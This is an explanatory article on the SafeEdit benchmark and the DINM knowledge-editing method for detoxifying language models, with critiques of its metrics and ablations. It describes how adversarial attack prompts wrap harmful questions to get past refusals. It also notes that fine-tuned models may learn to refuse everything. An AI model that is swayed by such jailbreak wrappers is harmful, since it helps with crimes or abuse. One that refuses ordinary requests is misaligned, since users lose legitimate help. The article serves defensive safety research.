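# Detoxifying language models by knowledge editing: the SafeEdit benchmark and the DINM method

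## What detoxification by editing means, and how SafeEdit tests it

Detoxification by knowledge editing means changing a small, chosen part of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it refuses harmful requests. Knowledge editing was first used to correct single facts in a trained model without retraining it. In this literature, "detoxification" covers harmful answers of any kind, including instructions for a crime, as well as rude or hateful language.

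*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Zhejiang University, appeared at the ACL conference in Bangkok in August 2024. It introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark for detoxification by editing, and an editing method called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). DINM picks one layer of the model and tunes one weight matrix in it on a single example.

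### The task

An edit begins with one adversarial query and two answers to it, one safe and one unsafe. The query is a harmful question wrapped in an attack prompt, which is text meant to get past the model's refusals. The editor has to change the weights so that the model answers this query and others like it safely, while leaving its other behavior unchanged. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025), which introduced a later method called ToxEdit, includes that last condition in its definition of the task: on normal input, the edited model's replies should remain as similar as possible to the original model's.

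Let q be the harmful question, a the attack prompt, and X = [q, a] the two joined together. The edit replaces the weights W of the original model f with W′. The edited model should answer X and other harmful inputs X′ safely, and its answer to a harmless input Xₙ should be close to the original model's.

Detoxifying a model by editing is difficult mostly because the edit must also work on harmful requests other than the one it was made on. An edit to a fact should stay narrow. If the new fact is that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, the model should repeat it however the question is phrased, but should still place Big Ben in London. A detoxifying edit needs to spread much further. An edit made on a question about theft is of little use unless the model also stops helping with, say, violence, and the edit must leave answers to ordinary requests unchanged.

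### What the edit changes

The models in the paper, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1, are small open models from 2023. Both are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in these two models, and each layer adds something to every vector. A token's hidden state at a layer is its vector as it leaves that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

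Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately, using two weight matrices. The first matrix expands the incoming vector x to a greater length, a simple non-linear function σ reshapes the result, and the second matrix brings it back to the original length:

FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

(LLaMA and Mistral models have an additional gating matrix in the first step, which we can ignore here.) The values σ(W₁x) that enter the second matrix are called its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights in W₂ are fixed after training. We can therefore alter the block's output by changing either the weights in W₂ or the activations that reach them. DINM edits the weights of one such second matrix, which in LLaMA2-7B-Chat holds about 45 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, or less than one percent.

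Two well-known fact editors also work on that matrix. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats it as a kind of lookup table, in which the activations for a thing's name are the key and the output is what the model has stored about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME takes the activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", works out which output would make the model say "Rome", and makes the smallest suitable change to the matrix so that those activations produce that output. MEMIT extends this method to thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

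Both methods therefore need a subject, a named thing at a known place in the sentence. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversarial query usually has no clear subject. It may surround the harmful question with several paragraphs of scene-setting, and the harm in the answer comes from the meaning of the whole passage, so no single word can serve as the key. There is also no new fact to store. An editor for this task has to find where to edit the network some other way, and DINM does so by comparing the model's hidden states for the safe and the unsafe answer.

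The usual alternatives to editing train the model on many examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs harmful queries with safe answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred and a rejected answer for each query, here the safe and the unsafe one, and widens the gap in probability between them. It measures this gap relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, which keeps the new model from drifting too far. Both methods need thousands of examples where DINM needs one, and any claim for editing has to be tested against them.

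### How the authors built SafeEdit

Wang and colleagues say that earlier detoxification datasets covered only a few kinds of harm and left out attack prompts. Attack prompts matter because a safety-trained chat model already refuses most harmful questions asked plainly, but tends to fail when someone disguises the question.

For SafeEdit, GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories, 540 in all. The categories include offensiveness, bias, physical harm, illegal activities and political sensitivity. SafeEdit also has 48 attack prompts of four types, some from earlier jailbreak research. Any attack prompt can be combined with any question, which makes 25,920 possible queries.

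The authors got the unsafe reference answer by giving the full adversarial query to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that such prompts could fool. They got the safe reference answer by giving GPT-4 the question without the attack prompt. A round of quality control followed.

The safe answer was therefore written without the attack prompt, so training on it teaches a model to respond as though that prompt were absent, which is a sensible goal. Neither answer comes from the model under test. An unsafe answer in the data shows that text-davinci-003 responded unsafely to the query, but LLaMA2-7B-Chat may well have refused it before any edit. A high score after an edit therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison.

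SafeEdit uses fewer than a third of the possible queries. In the test set, 10 questions from each of the 9 categories meet 15 attack prompts:

10 × 9 × 15 = 1,350 instances

The training set has 4,050 instances and the validation set has 2,700. The same arithmetic gives both sizes if 30 questions per category went to training and 20 to validation. With the 10 in the test set, that would account for all 60 questions in each category.

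SafeEdit uses each of its 1,350 test instances for both editing and evaluation. For each instance, an editor modifies a fresh copy of the original model, and that copy is then scored on the same query and on variations of it. The reported score is therefore an average over 1,350 separately edited models, each edited on only one example.

SFT and DPO do not fit this procedure because they train a single model on thousands of examples. The authors therefore added another test set, SafeEdit_test_ALL, to compare them with the editing methods. Each method trains or edits on its own data (DINM still on one instance), and the resulting models all answer the same set of malicious inputs, none of which were used for training or editing. This test is also closer to what a developer would care about, because a developer ships one model and cannot make a new edit for every attack.

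### Deciding whether an answer is safe

Such a test produces many thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so a classifier labels them. To build theirs, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a mid-sized language model that is good at classifying text, on 1,800 answers they had labelled by hand. The classifier reached about 97% accuracy, compared with 86% for the model it started from.

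Raising the classifier's accuracy from 86% to 97% cuts the number of wrong labels in one pass through the test set from about 190 to about 40, if that accuracy carries over to the answers of edited models. Forty wrong labels are still about 3% of the test set, so a three-point gap between two methods may reflect classifier error. This is a particular concern if the edited models' answers differ in style, since a classifier can err more often on one style than on another.

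An edit can also damage a model so badly that it returns nothing. The authors count an empty output as neutral. Output that has degenerated into repetition is not given this neutral label and can be classified as safe. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) used a separate degeneration detector alongside the safety classifier.

### The scores

Defense success (DS) is the share of adversarial queries that a model answers safely after an edit on that same query. If C is the classifier, then

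DS = average over all instances of 1[ C(f_W′([q, a])) = safe ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a safe answer and 0 otherwise. On its own DS proves little. An editor that has just trained a model on a query ought to get that query right.

Defense generalization (DG) changes the input, as test case 19 shows. Its harmful question concerns stolen art, and its attack prompt is a block of general-purpose text meant to stop a model from refusing. The editor receives the two joined together, along with a safe and an unsafe answer. After the edit, the model receives five inputs.

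| Score | Harmful question | Attack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DS | stolen art | the one from the edit |
| DG onlyQ | stolen art | none |
| DG otherA | stolen art | a different one |
| DG otherQ | a different one | the one from the edit |
| DG otherAQ | a different one | a different one |

Each variation tests for a shortcut the model might have learned from the edit. A model that learned to refuse whenever that particular attack prompt appears would pass DS and DG otherQ but fail DG otherA, which uses another of the 48 prompts. A model that learned to refuse anything to do with stolen art would pass DS, DG onlyQ and DG otherA but fail DG otherQ, which pairs the same attack prompt with a question about something else. Only DG otherAQ rules out both shortcuts, because its input has nothing in common with the edit except that it is a harmful question in some disguise. This makes it the most useful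 single number in a table of SafeEdit results.

DG onlyQ is the easiest of the five for a chat model with safety training. It is still useful because an edit could in principle tie refusal so closely to the presence of an attack prompt that the model would answer the plain question again.

A model that refused every request would get full marks on all five scores, so SafeEdit has three more to guard against this and other damage. Two of them use standard datasets of ordinary tasks. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, and the score is the share the model answers correctly. XSum consists of news articles with one-sentence summaries, and the score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the model's summary shares with the reference. For case 19, the same copy of the model that was edited to refuse help with stolen art also answers trivia questions and summarizes news articles, and a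 drop in score from the original model counts as a side effect. Neither dataset contains harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which one would expect an over-cautious model to refuse first.

The third score, fluency, looks at the answers to the malicious inputs themselves. It rests on n-grams, which are runs of neighbouring words, here two or three at a time. If f(k) is the share of the n-grams in an answer that are the n-gram k, the entropy is

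−Σ f(k) · log₂ f(k)

and fluency is a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples. An answer that repeats one word for ever scores 0. An answer with 64 word pairs, all different, scores 6 on pairs, since log₂ 64 = 6.

The fluency score measures less than its name suggests. It is based on entropy, which falls when a text repeats itself but also when a text is short. A refusal of twelve different words has eleven pairs and ten triples of consecutive words, so it scores about 3.4 however well it reads. A low score may mean that the edit broke the model or that the model has learned to refuse in one sentence, and somebody has to read the answers to find out which.

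### The NLPCC 2024 shared task

SafeEdit was soon used outside the paper. NLPCC, a Chinese conference on natural language processing, runs yearly competitions called shared tasks. In Track 2 of its Shared Task 10 in 2024, teams had to detoxify LLaMA2-7B-Chat with SafeEdit data. Under the rules on the organisers' page, zjunlp's *[NLPCC 2024] Shared Task 10* (2024), teams could change the weights by any method, filter incoming queries or add protective prompts, but they could not filter the model's output. The only supervised data they could use were SafeEdit's training and validation sets and three instances set aside for editing. The test set was SafeEdit_test_ALL, with answers of up to 600 tokens.

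The organisers kept two of the five safety scores, DG onlyQ and DG otherAQ, along with fluency, TriviaQA and XSum. They added three more tests of general ability: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They also published baselines for SFT, which fine-tunes the entire model, and DINM, which uses one instance.

| | Unedited | SFT | DPO | DINM |
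|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG onlyQ | 84.44 | 91.85 | 91.11 | 93.33 |
| DG otherAQ | 47.41 | 70.74 | 77.28 | 86.05 |
| Fluency | 6.16 | 3.27 | 3.59 | 5.87 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.93 | 54.63 | 54.05 | 48.89 |
| TriviaQA | 55.15 | 54.63 | 50.14 | 53.37 |
| XSum | 22.29 | 24.05 | 24.09 | 20.22 |
| MMLU | 38.23 | 41.78 | 42.35 | 43.58 |
| GSM8K | 27.22 | 26.69 | 27.90 | 26.54 |
| Average | 40.98 | 45.96 | 46.31 | 47.23 |

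The first column shows that attack prompts make LLaMA2-7B-Chat much less safe. Without any edit, the model answers 84% of the plain harmful questions safely, but only 47% when an attack prompt surrounds the question. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, though almost half of the attacks already fail against the unedited model.

The average is a poor guide because it barely reflects fluency. It is the unweighted mean of the eight rows above it, seven of which run from 0 to 100, while fluency is around 6 for normal text. When SFT nearly halves the fluency score, from 6.16 to 3.27, the average drops by only 0.36 points, and a three-point gain on any other test would more than offset that. A team trying to maximize the average therefore had almost no reason to keep the model's refusals readable.

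The leaderboard on the organisers' page stayed blank. They last updated it on 12 June 2024, eight days before the deadline for results. dblp's *NLPCC 2024* listing of the proceedings includes an eleven-page overview of the shared task by Chenxi Wang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the SafeEdit paper. The same volume has a paper by Qingquan Li, Wenlong Du and Jin Liu on detoxification by Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The paper probably describes an entry in this track, judging by its title and its place among the competition papers.

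## How DINM finds a layer and edits it

DINM first chooses a layer and then tunes one matrix in it. Its name refers to monitoring a patient's nerve signals during surgery.

### Choosing the layer

DINM first runs the safe and the unsafe answer through the unedited model and records the hidden states at every layer. It then picks the layer ℓ at which the two sets of states lie furthest apart:

ℓ_toxic = the ℓ that maximizes ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

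The double bars stand for the L2 distance, the straight-line distance in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* calls the chosen layer the toxic layer. The paper does not explain how to line up the tokens of two answers that differ in length.

The distance reflects every difference between the two answers, including tone, format and vocabulary as well as harmfulness. In the stolen-art case, the safe answer is a short apology with a reason, and the unsafe one is a plan in numbered steps.

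Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DSCD* that using one layer for a whole answer is too coarse, because toxic information may be in different layers for different tokens. Their method adjusts the next-token probabilities as the model writes, without changing the weights. It starts from DINM's toxic layer but picks a contrasting "safety layer" separately for each token.

### Tuning one matrix

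DINM next freezes every weight in the model except the second feed-forward matrix of the toxic layer. The authors call this matrix the toxic region and chose it because it has final control over the feed-forward block's output.

Ten gradient steps follow, each of which changes the matrix slightly so as to lower a loss with two terms:

L_total = c_edit · L_e + L_c

The first term rewards the safe answer:

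L_e = −log P_Wₜ( Y_safe | [X; S] )

Here X is the adversarial query, Y_safe is the safe answer, and Wₜ is the weights after t steps. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so L_e is a sum with one term per token. A token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to L_e, while one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. The edit therefore mainly raises the probability of the words in the refusal that the model was least likely to write.

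S is the suffix prompt, a fixed text that DINM appends to every user query during the edit. It begins "If the user's request is reasonable, give the correct answer" and ends by asking for "the right response". Anyone who uses the edited model as the authors did has to keep appending this text to every query.

The second term protects ordinary behavior:

L_c = KL( P_Wₜ( · | [q_cons; S] ) ‖ P_W( · | [q_cons; S] ) )

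The harmless request q_cons comes from a public set of instructions. In the stolen-art case, it is a question about the pros and cons of dulling one's hearing with loud music. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the edited model's probabilities P with the original model's probabilities Q by summing P · log(P/Q) over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. At the first step the models are identical, so L_c has no effect and only L_e changes the weights. From the second step on, L_c penalizes changes that alter the reply to the harmless request.

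The authors set c_edit to 0.1 for both models. The learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a fifty-fold difference. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* later found that the results are very sensitive to the learning rate.

The loss does not include the unsafe answer. Once DINM has chosen a layer, the rest is fine-tuning one matrix on a single example, with a penalty for side effects, so the choice of layer is the most distinctive part of the method. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* describes DINM as the only knowledge editor, to its authors' knowledge, that chooses where to edit by looking for toxicity.

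### Whether the distance locates toxicity

For Mistral, DINM chose layer 32, the last layer, in all 1,350 test instances, so a fixed rule of editing the last layer could replace the search. The paper's table of settings for Mistral lists 32 as the toxic layer. For LLaMA2, DINM chose layer 29 in 1,147 instances, layer 30 in 182 and layer 32 in 21.

Late layers may have an advantage that has nothing to do with toxicity, because the L2 distance depends on how long the vectors are. If two vectors both have length r and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

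2r · sin(θ/2)

Doubling r while the angle stays the same doubles the distance. So if hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the formula will tend to favor late layers for any pair of answers.

Hidden states do tend to get longer with depth in "pre-norm" transformers such as LLaMA2 and Mistral. Each block in these models rescales its input to a standard size but adds its output to a running total that nothing rescales. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains the growth with a simple case. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L, so the length grows roughly as √L. A later layer then has to add a longer vector to have the same influence, which speeds up the growth. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) had already derived an expected squared length that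 rises linearly with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper bound that allows exponential growth.

The vectors also lengthen in trained models, as the theory predicts, but by varying amounts. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that their length grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues did not edit any of these models, so it remains an inference that growing vectors push DINM toward late layers. Length is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, and if the states kept growing to the end, DINM would have chosen layer 32 for LLaMA2 too, but it chose layer 29 in 85% of cases.

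A longer vector also makes little difference to later layers, since each block rescales its input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes size as "close to free in the forward direction". A large raw distance at layer 32 is therefore weak evidence that the model separates safe from unsafe text best there. One could check by dividing the distance by the vectors' length, or by measuring the distance between two harmless answers on different subjects. If harmless pairs are also furthest apart at layer 32, the method is not finding toxicity. Wang and colleagues report neither check.

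*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* found evidence of toxic memories in the early feed-forward layers of GPT-2-XL, at the opposite end of the network from the layer DINM edits. Editing those early layers cut toxic output from 62.86% to 28.61%. The two results can both be right, since that paper studied an older model and toxic replies to innocuous-looking prompts. But they make it harder to assume that toxicity is always stored in the same part of a transformer.

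### Localization and editing

Even if DINM did find where a model represents toxicity, that might not be the best place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. It used causal tracing, the technique behind ROME's choice of layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts "France". It then restores the original internal values at a few neighboring layers and measures how far the probability of "France" recovers. A strong recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

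Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce, and used ROME to overwrite each one at various layers. Where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. They suggest that a model builds up information gradually over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

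They caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, and DINM differs from their setting in both how it locates a layer and what it targets. Their result is still relevant to interpreting DINM's success, because the choice of layer can matter a great deal even when the localization method has nothing to do with why a layer works. Testing whether localization helps requires editing other layers and comparing the results.

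### The ablations

Wang and colleagues did this in a set of ablations, experiments that each remove one component of a method. The table shows the average of DS and the four DG scores, along with DG otherAQ, in which both the question and the attack prompt are new.

| | Mistral, average | Mistral, DG otherAQ | LLaMA2, average | LLaMA2, DG otherAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 46.10 | 48.70 | 43.70 | 21.15 |
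| Suffix prompt, no edit | 71.64 | 74.81 | 64.75 | 55.33 |
| Edit, no suffix prompt | 80.33 | 60.60 | 81.74 | 52.17 |
| DINM at a random layer | 67.88 | 62.07 | 80.26 | 60.07 |
| DINM without the KL term | 97.40 | 93.37 | 89.96 | 76.67 |
| Full DINM | 96.55 | 93.59 | 88.59 | 77.54 |

Editing a random layer instead of the toxic one lowers the score by 28.67 points on Mistral and 8.33 on LLaMA2. The authors conclude that locating the toxic layer is important. But the "random layer" row for Mistral matches the appendix's row for layer 1 in every column. The appendix also has results for two other layers.

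| Layer edited in Mistral | DS | DG otherAQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.57 | 62.07 | 67.88 |
| 15 | 80.75 | 68.72 | 76.73 |
| 31 | 75.59 | 77.89 | 77.57 |
| 32 (DINM's choice) | 95.41 | 93.59 | 96.55 |

The main comparison for Mistral thus uses the worst of the three alternatives. Layer 32 still has a large advantage over layer 31, but it is 19 points rather than about 29.

The authors interpret these results as showing that an edit works better the closer it is to the toxic layer. DG otherAQ rises steadily with depth, but the average gains less than one point between layers 15 and 31, then 19 points between layers 31 and 32. If toxicity were concentrated in the late layers, layer 31 should do nearly as well as layer 32. Part of layer 32's lead may come from its position, since no later layer can dilute the edit before the model predicts the next word.

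The DS column raises another doubt. After edits at layers 1, 15 and 31, the model still answered about a fifth to nearly a third of the queries unsafely, even after training on those same queries, so these edits had barely worked. The paper lists one learning rate for Mistral, and if that rate applied to every layer, the other layers may have needed larger steps. The LLaMA2 results, which used a much higher learning rate, also suggest this. LLaMA2's random-layer edit reached a DS of 96.88, and the loss from dropping localization was much smaller. The remaining loss was mostly on unfamiliar attack prompts, where DG otherAQ fell from 77.54 to 60.07.

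The evidence supports the claim that layer 32 was the best of four layers to edit in Mistral under one set of settings, but it does not establish that measuring distances was necessary to find it. For LLaMA2, it would be useful to compare choosing a layer for each instance with always editing layer 29.

#### The suffix prompt

The suffix prompt alone, with no change to the weights, produces about half of DINM's full gain. It raises the average by 25.5 points on Mistral (51% of the gain) and 21.1 points on LLaMA2 (47%).

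The edit alone does better on average than the suffix prompt alone, achieving 68% of the full gain on Mistral and 85% on LLaMA2. The two components' shares add up to more than 100% because their effects overlap. The edit alone raises DS to 99.06 on Mistral and 97.82 on LLaMA2, so it works very well on the query used for training. But on DG otherAQ, which tests new questions with new attack prompts, the suffix prompt alone beats it by 14 points on Mistral and 3 on LLaMA2.

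The suffix prompt is a mild sentence that never mentions safety, and its position may be one reason it helps so much. Some SafeEdit attack prompts, including the one in the stolen-art case, end with an unfinished line such as "Step 1, I will", which can lead the model to carry on writing the plan. Adding the suffix prompt after that line means the input no longer ends with it.

The authors also tried a stronger suffix prompt, which tells the model to "directly refuse unsafe user requests". It raised the edited Mistral's DG otherAQ from 93.59 to 99.70, and LLaMA2's score for new attack prompts on the same question (DG otherA) from 77.28 to 90.89. However, Mistral's average general performance, which combines fluency, TriviaQA and XSum, fell by 11.17%. The authors kept the milder prompt for DINM. They did not report results for the stronger prompt without an edit, so it is unclear how much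 the edit still adds.

#### The KL term and the padding

Removing the KL term changes little. Safety improves by about one point on both models, as expected without the term's constraint on the edit. On Mistral, the TriviaQA score falls from 47.53 to 46.05 and XSum from 13.01 to 12.01. On LLaMA2, TriviaQA rises from 53.37 to 54.75. The term is meant to protect general abilities, but these scores provide little evidence that it does, perhaps because it constrains the model's behavior on only one harmless request.

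The placement of padding, the filler tokens that programs often add to bring texts to the same length, matters far more. The authors put the padding on the right when they edited LLaMA2. Putting it on the left lowered DG otherAQ from 77.54 to 62.15 and raised fluency from 5.28 to 6.27. That 15-point drop is almost as large as the one from editing a random layer, so anyone who tries to reproduce DINM should check this setting first.

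### Transfer between kinds of harm

Editing a model on one category of harm also protects it against the others. Wang and colleagues edited each model on a question from one of SafeEdit's nine categories and tested it on all nine, using only malicious inputs that had drawn unsafe responses from the unedited model. On LLaMA2, the edited model responded safely to between 73% and 83% of the inputs from other categories. For example, after an edit on an offensiveness question, it responded safely to 83.33% of the bias inputs and 73.21% of the political sensitivity inputs. On Mistral, every rate was above 95%.

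*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* hypothesizes that different kinds of harm trigger toxicity in the same region of the model, so one edit can deal with all of them. As evidence, it notes that DINM chose layer 32 for every Mistral instance, whatever the category, and mostly layer 29 for LLaMA2. The project page adds that Mistral's stronger transfer further supports the hypothesis, since its toxic layer never varies.

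This argument depends on the distance measure identifying toxicity. If late layers have the largest distances because their vectors are longer, DINM would choose the same layer for every category even if the model handled each kind of harm differently. A comparison between two models is weak evidence about the cause, because the models also differ in their training and in the learning rate of the edit.

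The data suggest a simpler explanation. GPT-4 wrote SafeEdit's safe answers under instructions to begin with "I am sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request" and then give a reason, so an edit on any category teaches the model much the same opening. A model that starts a reply with an apology will usually go on to refuse, whether the question was about theft or violence. One edit could therefore transfer to every category by making refusals more likely in general, without removing a shared source of toxicity.

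The suffix prompt probably contributes too, because it is the same for all nine categories and works on new questions without an edit. The transfer experiment has no comparison with the suffix prompt alone, so its figures don't separate the prompt's effect from the edit's. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* adds that the original analysis of generalization did not account for answers that had collapsed into repetition.

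## How DINM compares with other editors, SFT and DPO

### Other editors

Wang and colleagues tested DINM against three other model editing methods. FT-L fine-tunes the feed-forward weights of a single layer on the edit example. MEND trains small helper networks that convert the gradient from one example into a weight change. Ext-Sub trains one add-on module on good answers and another on bad ones, isolates what is specific to the second module, and subtracts it from the model.

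The table shows the average DG scores reported in the paper.

| | LLaMA2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.51 | 47.30 |
| FT-L | 74.04 | 57.38 |
| MEND | 62.47 | 66.12 |
| Ext-Sub | 58.92 | 53.12 |
| DINM | 86.74 | 96.84 |

DINM leads by about 13 points on LLaMA2 and 31 on Mistral. The FT-L averages appear to include DS by mistake, so DINM's real lead over FT-L is larger. On LLaMA2, FT-L's four DG scores average 68.12, and the average reaches 74.04 only if DS is included as a fifth score. The same correction lowers FT-L's Mistral average from 57.38 to about 54, barely better than the unedited model.

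The separate LLaMA2 scores are more informative than the averages.

| | DS | DG onlyQ | DG otherA | DG otherQ | DG otherAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.44 | 84.30 | 22.00 | 46.59 | 21.15 |
| FT-L | 97.70 | 89.67 | 47.48 | 96.53 | 38.81 |
| DINM | 96.02 | 95.58 | 77.28 | 96.55 | 77.54 |

FT-L slightly beats DINM on the edited query, though the gap is smaller than the classifier's error rate. It does as well as DINM on a new question inside the same attack prompt. But its score halves when the original question comes with a different attack prompt, and falls to 38.81 when both change. This would happen if FT-L had mostly taught the model to refuse whenever it sees the original attack prompt. DINM depends on that prompt too, but much less. Its score drops by about 19 points when the prompt changes.

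The suffix prompt may explain much of DINM's advantage here. The paper does not say whether the models edited by the other methods also received it. If they did not, the comparison was unequal, because the suffix prompt alone gives unedited LLaMA2 a much higher DG otherAQ score than FT-L does. Without the suffix prompt, DINM's lead over FT-L on that test would be 13 points instead of 39. DINM keeps more than half of its lead when it edits a random layer, so the lead does not depend entirely on finding the right layer either.

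EasyEdit, the ZJUNLP group's own editing toolkit, added a single-layer fine-tuning method called FT-M on 1 March 2024, the month the SafeEdit preprint appeared. FT-M trains one feed-forward layer with a loss on the target answer alone, and it is better than FT-L according to the toolkit's release notes. DINM's editing loss L_e has much the same form as FT-M's loss, so FT-M with the suffix prompt would be a good baseline for measuring what DINM's layer search and KL term add.

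### SFT and DPO

The comparison with fine-tuning uses SafeEdit_test_ALL, where every model answers the same malicious inputs. The safety score in the table below is the mean of DG onlyQ and DG otherAQ. Unedited LLaMA2 scores 65.93, and unedited Mistral answers 51.24% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

| | SFT | DPO | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, safety | 81.30 | 84.20 | 92.20 |
| Mistral, safety | 87.53 | 93.70 | 97.12 |
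| Mistral, TriviaQA | 10.25 | 6.12 | 42.88 |

SFT and DPO had SafeEdit's 4,050 training instances to learn from, while each DINM edit used one. DINM's result is therefore impressive for its efficiency, and the project page for *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* presents it that way, saying that DINM "can rival or even outperform DPO".

The suffix prompt also complicates this comparison. It added 21 points to unedited LLaMA2, and DINM leads DPO on LLaMA2 by only 8 points. The prompt would probably add less to a model that DPO had already made safer, but even a smaller gain could close the gap. A fair test would append the same sentence to every model's input.

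#### Memory

DINM also needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. A common training setup with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes for each trainable weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a high-precision copy and two running averages. Fine-tuning all 6.7 billion weights of LLaMA2 this way takes about 107 GB, not counting the values stored while processing the text. DPO's frozen copy of the starting model adds about 13 GB if it stays in memory.

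DINM has to hold the model's weights, also about 13 GB at 2 bytes each, but it trains only about 45 million of them. Their gradients and optimizer values take up less than 1 GB. When the toxic layer is layer 29, DINM also doesn't need to calculate gradients for the 28 layers before it.

DINM needs less memory than full fine-tuning because it trains few weights, but methods other than knowledge editing can also train few weights. LoRA, for example, freezes the model and trains small added matrices, and developers often use it for SFT and DPO.

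#### Three edits and three different scores

DINM's scores on this test are averages over only three edits, each on a different instance, while the main SafeEdit test averages over 1,350. One unlucky choice of instance can therefore have a large effect. If one of the three edited models scored 12 points lower, the average would fall by 4.

DINM's published scores for LLaMA2 vary by about four points. DINM scores 92.20 in the main table but 88.23 in a table in the preprint's appendix. The two tables also have different scores for the unedited model, so the edits alone cannot explain the difference, and comparing the appendix's DINM score with the main table's DPO score would be wrong. In the NLPCC (2024) shared-task baselines, DINM's two safety scores average 89.69, while the unedited, SFT and DPO scores are the same as in the main table.

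DINM still leads DPO in the shared-task figures, but by 5.5 points instead of 8. The ranking on LLaMA2 looks more reliable than the size of the gap. Readers would need the scores of individual edits, preferably many more than three, to judge how reliable the ranking is.

#### Why fine-tuning ruined Mistral's answers

After DPO, Mistral answers only 6% of the trivia questions correctly, down from 51%. DINM reduces its accuracy far less, but still by more than 8 points.

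SFT and DPO do not inevitably cause the damage seen in Mistral. In the shared-task baselines, LLaMA2's TriviaQA score fell by half a point after SFT and by 5 points after DPO.

A likely reason is that Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse some of them. LLaMA2-7B-Chat had already learned to answer ordinary questions before it was trained on SafeEdit. Mistral may have learned how to respond to users mainly from thousands of harmful queries paired with refusals, and a model trained that way could easily learn to refuse everything. Developers usually avoid this by mixing harmless requests with helpful answers into the training data. A comparison with SFT and DPO models trained on such a mixture would be better evidence of what editing can replace.

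The meaning of the safety scores also depends on the base model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had no safety training for attack prompts to bypass. Its unedited score on DG otherAQ is close to its overall DG average, whereas attack prompts make LLaMA2 far less safe. DINM is therefore teaching Mistral to refuse for the first time. The LLaMA2 results are better evidence about repairing a safety-trained model that is vulnerable to attack prompts.

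### Whether DINM erases toxicity

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* also proposes that DINM works differently from SFT and DPO. It suggests that SFT and DPO barely change the weights of the toxic region, but shift the activations flowing into it so that the model bypasses the region. DINM leaves those activations alone and makes the region itself less toxic. If so, DINM's protection might be harder to undo, because an attacker who defeated the bypass in a DPO-trained model would find the toxic region intact.

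#### Where the idea comes from

The bypass account of DPO comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019, and wrote the output of each feed-forward block as a sum:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each vᵢ is a column of the second matrix, and each mᵢ is the matching activation, which determines how strongly vᵢ affects the result. Each pair is often called a neuron.

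To find the toxic vectors, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states. Its training data was the Jigsaw collection of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy on comments held back for validation. The probe's weights form a direction w in the space of hidden states. They then looked for the vectors v that point most nearly the same way, using the cosine similarity:

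cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors that scored highest mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's hidden states cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors influence what the model writes.

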